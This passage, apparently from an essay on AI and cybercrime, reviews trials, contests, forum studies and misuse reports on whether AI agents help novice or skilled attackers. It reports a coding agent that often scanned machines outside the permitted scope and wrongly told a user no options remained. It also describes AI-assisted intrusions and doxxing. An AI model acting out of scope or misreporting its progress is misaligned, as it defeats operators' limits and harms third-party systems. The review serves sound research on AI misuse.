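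The most recent trial is less relevant to novices but shows more about what people contribute. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of testing computer systems for weaknesses. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same test network, but only one person in each pair could use a coding agent.

People with the agent scored 66 points on average, compared with 27 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it, but the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI. The results are not broken down by experience, so they don't show whether less experienced people gained more.

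The agent also attempted the task alone and scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but it never reached the internal network. The 20 people who used it intervened 1,131 times. They told the agent what to do next in nearly half of these interventions and corrected an error in only 40. One participant could tell from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate, which led to a repair. Another accepted the agent's claim that no options were left and stopped. A third heard much the same from the agent, told it to keep looking, and got in. None of these decisions required writing code, but they did require some sense of when to believe the agent.

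The agent did not reliably stay within its instructions. Fifteen of the 20 people who used it tested computers outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 who worked without it. Experts rejected 25.5% of the results reported by people with the agent. Based on Yu and colleagues' figures, the rejection rate for people without it was about 19%, so they also overstated their success, though somewhat less often.

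Two articles about NeuroGrid, a hacking contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without them, reach opposite conclusions about who benefits from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI's advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports big gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

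The contest can't settle the question because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a team's rank is a result of the contest, not a measure of its skill beforehand. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so almost any AI team would compare well with them.

None of these studies asked anyone to build a large program, and there seems to be no published trial of novices trying to build a large malicious one. The attack exercises also have a clear goal, such as gaining access to a computer, so even a novice can tell when they have succeeded. There is no such simple way to check that a large program with many features works.

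### Who gains most?

Some researchers think AI mainly speeds up people who are already skilled. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities up to the end of 2025, found that skilled people used AI for routine programming, instead of pasted code and reference sheets. Less skilled people got little out of it because they already had ready-made scripts.

Check Point Research reaches a similar view from criminal forums in early 2026, where most people asked for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. It thinks the best results come from combining security knowledge with a disciplined way of directing the model. But it notes that more capable people leave fewer traces on forums, so it has very little evidence about them.

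The ready-made scripts matter because criminals have never needed to write malware to use it. They could buy the UK seller's program for $400. AI may therefore change who can write malware more than who can attack with it, at least while malware remains easier to buy than to write.

Arctic Wolf instead emphasises new authors, arguing that AI has let people build tools that were previously beyond them. The trials by Aguirre's and Basque's teams support this view, since novices seemed to gain more than the more skilled participants in both. This doesn't contradict the evidence from the forums, because a beginner can improve a great deal and still fail, as almost everyone did on RAND's harder exercises. An expert who improves only a little still produces more working malware.

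The gap may also close as models improve, as the rerun of RAND's exercises and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* suggest. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps. Each generation did better than the one before. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. This took no particular technical skill from the operator, so a person can to some extent make up for a lack of skill by spending more on tokens.

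Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, makes the strongest claim. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one case, an activist working alone broke into at least 14 organisations and built a search service for exposing people linked to a political movement. The service had tests and held tens of millions of records. Anthropic says operations like these would, until recently, have needed many skilled people.

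The cases are stronger evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that the person needs no skill. The activist had built a custom tool for finding exposed passwords to AI services. Two members of another group were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it found that people still selected the targets and reviewed the results. Google's finding that attackers became more productive in late 2025 doesn't settle whether they need skill, because productivity can rise even if all of them are skilled.

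For small programs and attacks with an obvious test of success, the gap between novices and experts is probably closing quickly. That claim is much harder to make about large programs. The nearest example is DrawSolve, the large engineering program whose creator had to correct the agents constantly but knew enough engineering to recognise a wrong answer. A malware author who understands attacks but can't write the code would be in a similar position, and Elastic suspects that such a person produced VoidLink's rootkit. An author who understood neither attacks nor code couldn't tell a working program from one that doesn't work, like deepseek_rootkit.
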